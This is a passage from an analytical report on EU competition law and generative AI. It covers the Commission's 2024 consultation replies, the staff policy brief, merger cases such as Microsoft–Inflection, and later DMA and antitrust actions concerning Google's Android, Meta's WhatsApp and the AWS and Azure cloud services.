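The Commission's question about interoperability matters because a rival is much safer from foreclosure if it can change suppliers. In the margin squeeze example, a rival that could buy computing power elsewhere at 6 would earn 1 per unit instead of losing 1.

Respondents gave opposite answers, partly because they had different products in mind. ICC said models were generally interoperable and gave the example of Perplexity, an AI search service. Its free version combined an OpenAI model with Perplexity's own variant of Meta's Llama 2, and its paid version used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, writing mostly about clouds, said companies could not easily move important applications between Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It expected the Data Act, a new EU law, to abolish the fees that clouds charge for moving data out, but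 a company that moves also risks interrupting its service. Küsters and Kullas mentioned the time it takes to re-engineer an application for another cloud.

Both descriptions can be true. A developer who sends text to a model and gets text back can often replace the model with modest changes, whereas an application built around one cloud's databases and security tools is much harder to move. The large clouds also sell models from many developers in one catalogue, which the joint reply described as a way to lock customers in. The catalogues make it easier to change models, but only within the same cloud, so they probably increase competition between model developers while strengthening the cloud provider.

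Ordinary users may find it harder to switch chatbots over time. The Future of Life Institute noted OpenAI's recent announcement that ChatGPT would remember earlier conversations. A user who has spent a year teaching a chatbot their preferences would have to start again with another one, unless they could take that history with them.

### Who would earn the money

Few respondents predicted which part of the industry would earn the most. ICC listed ways to make money at every level, from selling chips to charging for chatbots, but did not rank them. ITIF argued that each component would earn what it contributes, because high profits attract new suppliers, who bring prices down. This argument holds only if new suppliers can enter quickly, which is hard in the chip industry.

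The civil society groups expected the large platforms to collect money from computing power, access to models, and app store fees on AI applications. Küsters and Kullas noted that Microsoft's revenue from its Azure cloud and related services rose by as much as 30% in the last quarter of 2023, although AI start-ups accounted for only part of the growth. They also worried about OpenAI's new store for customised versions of ChatGPT. Developers could reach a large audience there, but OpenAI could see which ideas succeeded and copy them.

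### Whether the law was enough

ICC, ITIF and CCIA Europe all said the EU needed no new competition law for generative AI. ICC thought that Articles 101 and 102 and merger control could deal with any problem, if necessary through new theories of harm (explanations of how a type of conduct damages competition). It found merger law already too unpredictable, because Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer deals below the EU thresholds to the Commission.

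ITIF pointed out that the EU had dealt with the rise of the internet without changing its core competition law. But the EU then adopted the DMA because it found that antitrust cases alone were not enough for the largest platforms, so the example supports new legislation at least as well as it supports waiting. CCIA Europe had a better argument for waiting, which was that the AI Act and several new data laws were about to change the market and nobody yet knew how.

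Those who wanted to use the DMA more widely started with cloud services, none of which the Commission had designated. The Future of Life Institute said the large providers missed the numerical tests because they have hardly any "end users" as the law defines the term. It proposed counting businesses that use a cloud for their own purposes, including AI labs, though that may not be enough to reach the required 45 million end users a month. The joint reply suggested a more practical route, a market investigation, after which the Commission can designate a company that does not meet the tests. It also asked the Commission to investigate whether to add foundation models to the DMA's list of services. Küsters and Kullas mentioned both investigations as options.

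The joint reply also asked for changes to merger control. The groups wanted the Commission to be able to review minority investments that give no control, as authorities in Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States can. They also wanted the law to presume that acquisitions by dominant companies are illegal unless the buyer shows otherwise. The effects of a merger are hard to predict, and the buyer knows more about its plans than the Commission does. But a presumption would also stop some harmless deals and, if ITIF is right about buyouts, reduce funding for start-ups. The Future of Life Institute went furthest. It wanted large cloud and model providers to be regulated like public utilities, and asked the Commission to consider barring companies from owning both AI models and other platforms that would let them abuse their position.

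The replies differed less on investigation tools. ICC wanted no new powers but thought authorities could use AI themselves, and ITIF accepted that methods built around market shares and tangible assets might need adjusting. The Future of Life Institute doubted the standard test for defining a market, which asks whether customers would switch after a small but lasting price rise. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot that many people use for free. The civil society groups did want a new power, to impose remedies on a whole market even if no company had broken the law. British and German authorities already had similar powers.

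The same groups pressed hardest for speed. SOMO, one of the signatories, noted in *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI* that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days, and argued that regulators had acted too late against the large platforms. Küsters and Kullas also thought that without rapid intervention one company could end up with the leading model, the app store and the main applications, much as Google had on smartphones. Yet they expected competition between models to improve in the longer term as Google and Mistral caught up with OpenAI, which weakens the case for acting quickly on the models themselves. The Austrian Federal Competition Authority also wanted to address possible problems early, and in 2024 it began a large expansion of its data analysis and AI department.

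## What the Commission did with the replies, 2024 to 2026

DG Competition presented the replies at a public workshop on 28 June 2024. According to Vandenborre's summary for the law firm Skadden, *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, the head of DG Competition, Olivier Guersent, reported that contributors saw data, computing power and expertise as the inputs most likely to keep newcomers out. Some had also asked for regulation to come neither too early nor too late.

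Vestager said that partnerships between large companies and small AI developers are generally good for competition but can also entrench a company's position, so she wanted to keep watching them. She announced a new round of requests for information about exclusivity clauses in these deals and about small AI models pre-installed on devices.

Lawyers from Google and Mistral sat on the panel on generative AI, along with a software professor and a data science executive from the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The panel agreed that the industry needs partnerships and that too much enforcement could deter large companies from making more of them. Google and Mistral both had such deals, and nobody on the panel represented a start-up that had failed to find a partner. The French competition authority, which published its own opinion on generative AI that day, was more cautious. Its president, Benoît Cœuré,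 said that some minority investments could weaken competition or lock companies in, and the authority wanted more transparency about them.

On another panel, a speaker asked whether authorities should judge AI mergers by a "balance of harms" instead of asking whether harm is more likely than not. Suppose a takeover has a 30% chance of costing consumers €1 billion and a 70% chance of saving them €100 million. The deal passes the usual test because harm is less likely than not, but the expected loss is €300 million and the expected gain only €70 million. The proposal would catch more takeovers of promising start-ups, but it relies on estimates that are very hard to make for a young market.

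On 23 July 2024, the Commission and the British and American competition authorities said in a joint statement that they were ready to act against anticompetitive practices in generative AI.

### The staff policy brief

Kowalski and colleagues published their policy brief on 19 September 2024. As a staff paper it does not bind the Commission, and it offers its market definitions only as starting points for investigations. It lists five risks:

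- Large companies could keep chips, cloud capacity, data or skilled staff from rivals, for example through exclusive contracts.
- Large model developers could use their market power to distort competition in AI applications, for example by displaying their own model more prominently than others or tying it to their search engine.
- Agreements between competitors could make them compete less or let them exchange sensitive information.
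- Integrated companies could squeeze their rivals' margins.
- Companies could use killer or reverse killer acquisitions to eliminate young competitors.

A partnership can raise several of these concerns at once. Microsoft, for example, supplied OpenAI with cloud computing while competing with it in chatbots.

Kowalski and colleagues named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as vertically integrated, whereas Microsoft had named only Google. This is partly because the brief's definition required only that a company combine cloud services, models and applications. That definition is more useful here, because a company can cut a rival off from its cloud whether or not it runs an app store.

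The brief also discussed how to measure a company's market share in antitrust cases. Authorities often use revenue, but many AI models earned little or nothing. Kowalski and colleagues suggested counting users, interactions, tokens, downloads or API requests instead, or looking at the cost and power of the computing used to answer prompts.

These measures can produce very different market shares. In a market with two services, one might have 10 million users who each process 1,000 tokens a day, and the other a million users who each process 50,000. The first would have 91% of the users, but the second would have 83% of the tokens. An authority could call either one dominant, so it would have to explain why its measure suits the case. For example, users matter more if the concern is access to consumers, and tokens may matter more if the concern is business demand for models.

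The brief accepts that partnerships may combine complementary skills to create a product that would not otherwise exist, spread expertise, or reduce costs and dependence when an input is scarce. To defend an agreement on these grounds under Article 101, companies must prove the benefits and show that consumers get a fair share of them, and that the restrictions are indispensable and do not eliminate competition. An exclusive cloud contract might fail this test if the start-up could have obtained the same computing power without exclusivity.

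According to the brief, the DMA can apply to generative AI in two ways. An AI company can qualify as a gatekeeper for its own service if the DMA lists that type of service, or an existing gatekeeper can build AI into a designated service, in which case the gatekeeper's duties also cover the AI features. Neither route covers a model developer that sells only access to its model.

The brief doesn't say how likely any of the five risks is, or what evidence would show that harm had begun. Almost any deal by a large technology company fits at least one of the risks, so a company that wants to stay within the law learns little about where the limit is. The best defence of the brief is that the limit depends on market power, which the Commission can establish only in an actual case. A warning can still be useful before then, especially in a market that might tip toward a single dominant company.

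### Two deals under the merger rules

Under EU merger law, a deal counts as a merger if it brings a lasting change in who controls a business, whatever the deal's form or size. The Commission provisionally found that Microsoft's investment of billions in OpenAI was not a merger, but it found that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, was.

Control can mean, for example, the power to veto a company's budget or its choice of top managers. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, even after Sam Altman returned and Microsoft received an observer's seat on the board. The seat carried no vote, and one crisis is weak evidence of lasting control. In March 2025, the British authority also declined to review the partnership. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, a lower standard than control,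 but had held that influence since 2019.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and almost all of its employees and took a non-exclusive licence. The Commission concluded that Microsoft had received everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Inflection also announced that it would focus on a different business, its AI studio. Microsoft had therefore taken over a functioning competitor without buying the company. This kind of deal is called an acqui-hire, and the finding matters because companies could otherwise avoid merger control by hiring a start-up's team instead of buying the start-up.

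Inflection's turnover was too low for the Commission to review the deal on its own initiative, but seven member states had requested a review under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. Since 2021, the Commission had encouraged such requests even from countries that could not review a deal under their own law. It had used this approach to review and then prohibit gene sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests.

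On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina case that a country with its own merger rules cannot refer a deal to the Commission if those rules do not allow the country to review it. The seven countries then withdrew their requests, and the Commission did not decide whether the Inflection deal harmed competition. In November 2024, the German authority also treated the deal as a merger but could not review it, because Inflection had had no substantial operations in Germany.

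The gap is narrower than the Inflection case suggests, because some countries let their authorities call in deals below the normal thresholds. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024 because it found that customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai. A small AI deal can therefore reach the Commission, but only if a country with such a power has a connection to the deal and decides to act.

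### Gemini Nano and the Android decision

Kowalski and colleagues reported that the questions about pre-installed models were aimed at agreements between Google and phone makers such as Samsung to pre-install Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone itself. DG Competition was looking into these agreements out of concern that other developers would find it harder to get their models onto those phones.

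The Commission later used the DMA to address AI on Android phones. On 27 January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify what Google must do under Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to let other companies' services work with their operating systems. It adopted a binding decision on 16 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) does not connect the decision with the 2024 consultation, although the two share a theme.

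About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. On these devices Google's assistant, Gemini, could do things that rival assistants mostly could not, such as respond to a spoken wake word or carry out tasks in other apps. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals free of charge. Google must also give rivals' services the same access to Gemini Nano as its own services, and let other developers run their own small models on equal terms. It must do most of this by 1 August 2027, but has a year longer to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

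The decision doesn't settle the original concern. Phone makers may still pre-install apps, choose the defaults and sell that promotional space. A rival will be able to build an equally capable assistant, but users may still have to find and install it, and many people keep the one that came with their phone.

Critics also think that Google keeps too much control. Five of the most sensitive features, including the one that lets an assistant operate other apps, are open only to certified services. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this gives Google back some of the discretion that an earlier draft had removed. As safeguards, the Commission requires independent third parties to take part in the certification, limits each assessment to four weeks, and bars Google from adding commercial conditions. Certification has a purpose, since an assistant that can read the screen and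 send messages could do a lot of damage, but the safeguards will work only if the criteria are clear.

The Commission adopted a second decision the same day, under Article 6(11) of the DMA. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The data covers what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. It can help a rival rank its results, but it does not replace Google's index of the web, whose value for training AI models had come up in the consultation. Google can appeal both decisions in court.

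### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission used antitrust law against Meta. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and a smaller assistant, Luzia, had become available on WhatsApp through an interface Meta had built for businesses. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants other than its own. The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

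The Commission opened an investigation under Article 102 on 4 December 2025. Meta replaced the ban with a fee on 4 March 2026. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, puts the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. A user who received ten replies a day would cost the developer between €14.70 and €39.69 a month, before computing costs. A typical chat subscription of about $20 a month would cover the lower amount but not the higher one, and a free assistant would have no subscription revenue to cover either.

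On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission provisionally found that WhatsApp was dominant among consumer messaging apps and that both the ban and the fee were abusive. The order was only the second interim order since the current antitrust procedure took effect in 2004. The Commission acted before finishing its investigation because small assistants might otherwise have lost their chance to challenge the large ones.

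The legal reasoning goes further than in earlier cases. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company normally has to share its infrastructure only if rivals cannot do without it. WhatsApp probably would not meet that condition, because people can also use an assistant through its own app or website. But in a 2025 judgment on Google's Android Auto, the Court held that the condition does not apply if the company developed the infrastructure for others to use. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp decision was the only one of 676 Commission decisions to cite that judgment.

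Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said that European businesses that pay for the interface would be subsidising OpenAI and other very large companies (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair point, since OpenAI and Microsoft have many other ways to reach users, but free access would still matter a lot to a company like Luzia. A more serious objection is that a company has less reason to open its service if it may not be able to close it again or charge for it later. The Commission answered that Meta had already chosen to invest and grant access, which addresses Meta's incentives but leaves out companies that have yet to decide whether to open their services.

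The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or for three years at most. It leaves open what fee, if any, would be lawful. Meta said it would appeal, and the main investigation continues. Ribera (2026), Vestager's successor as competition commissioner, hoped to reach a decision before the three years were over.

### Publishers, YouTube and cloud services

On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into Google's use of other people's content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI-generated search answers without proper payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Google Search. It is also examining YouTube, where creators must let Google use their videos, including to train AI, while Google bars rival developers from training on them. Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute had raised some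 of these issues in their replies. The investigation has no deadline, and opening it does not mean the Commission has found an infringement.

On 18 November 2025, the Commission began to investigate whether two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, should be gatekeepers under the DMA. Neither met the numerical tests, so the Commission used the market investigation that the civil society groups had recommended in their joint reply. To designate a service this way, it must show that the service is an important gateway to customers and has an entrenched position.

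On 25 June 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure both qualified as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes them as the largest and second-largest cloud providers in the EU. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, a Chinese news report, the Commission found that the two companies' AI tools and partners had become decisive in how businesses choose a cloud provider. It also found that high switching costs kept customers from leaving, which fits what several respondents had said in 2024.

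In October 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a final decision. The Commission did not issue one in November. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources still expected the designation but that the Commission had not confirmed it. If it goes ahead, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. The Data Act will give customers some help sooner by banning charges for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027.

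The Commission also had to review the DMA by May 2026, and its public consultation in summer 2025 included questions about AI. Adding generative AI to the law's list of services would require new legislation. The decisions on Android and search data did not require any, and neither does designating AWS and Azure, because the list already covered those services.
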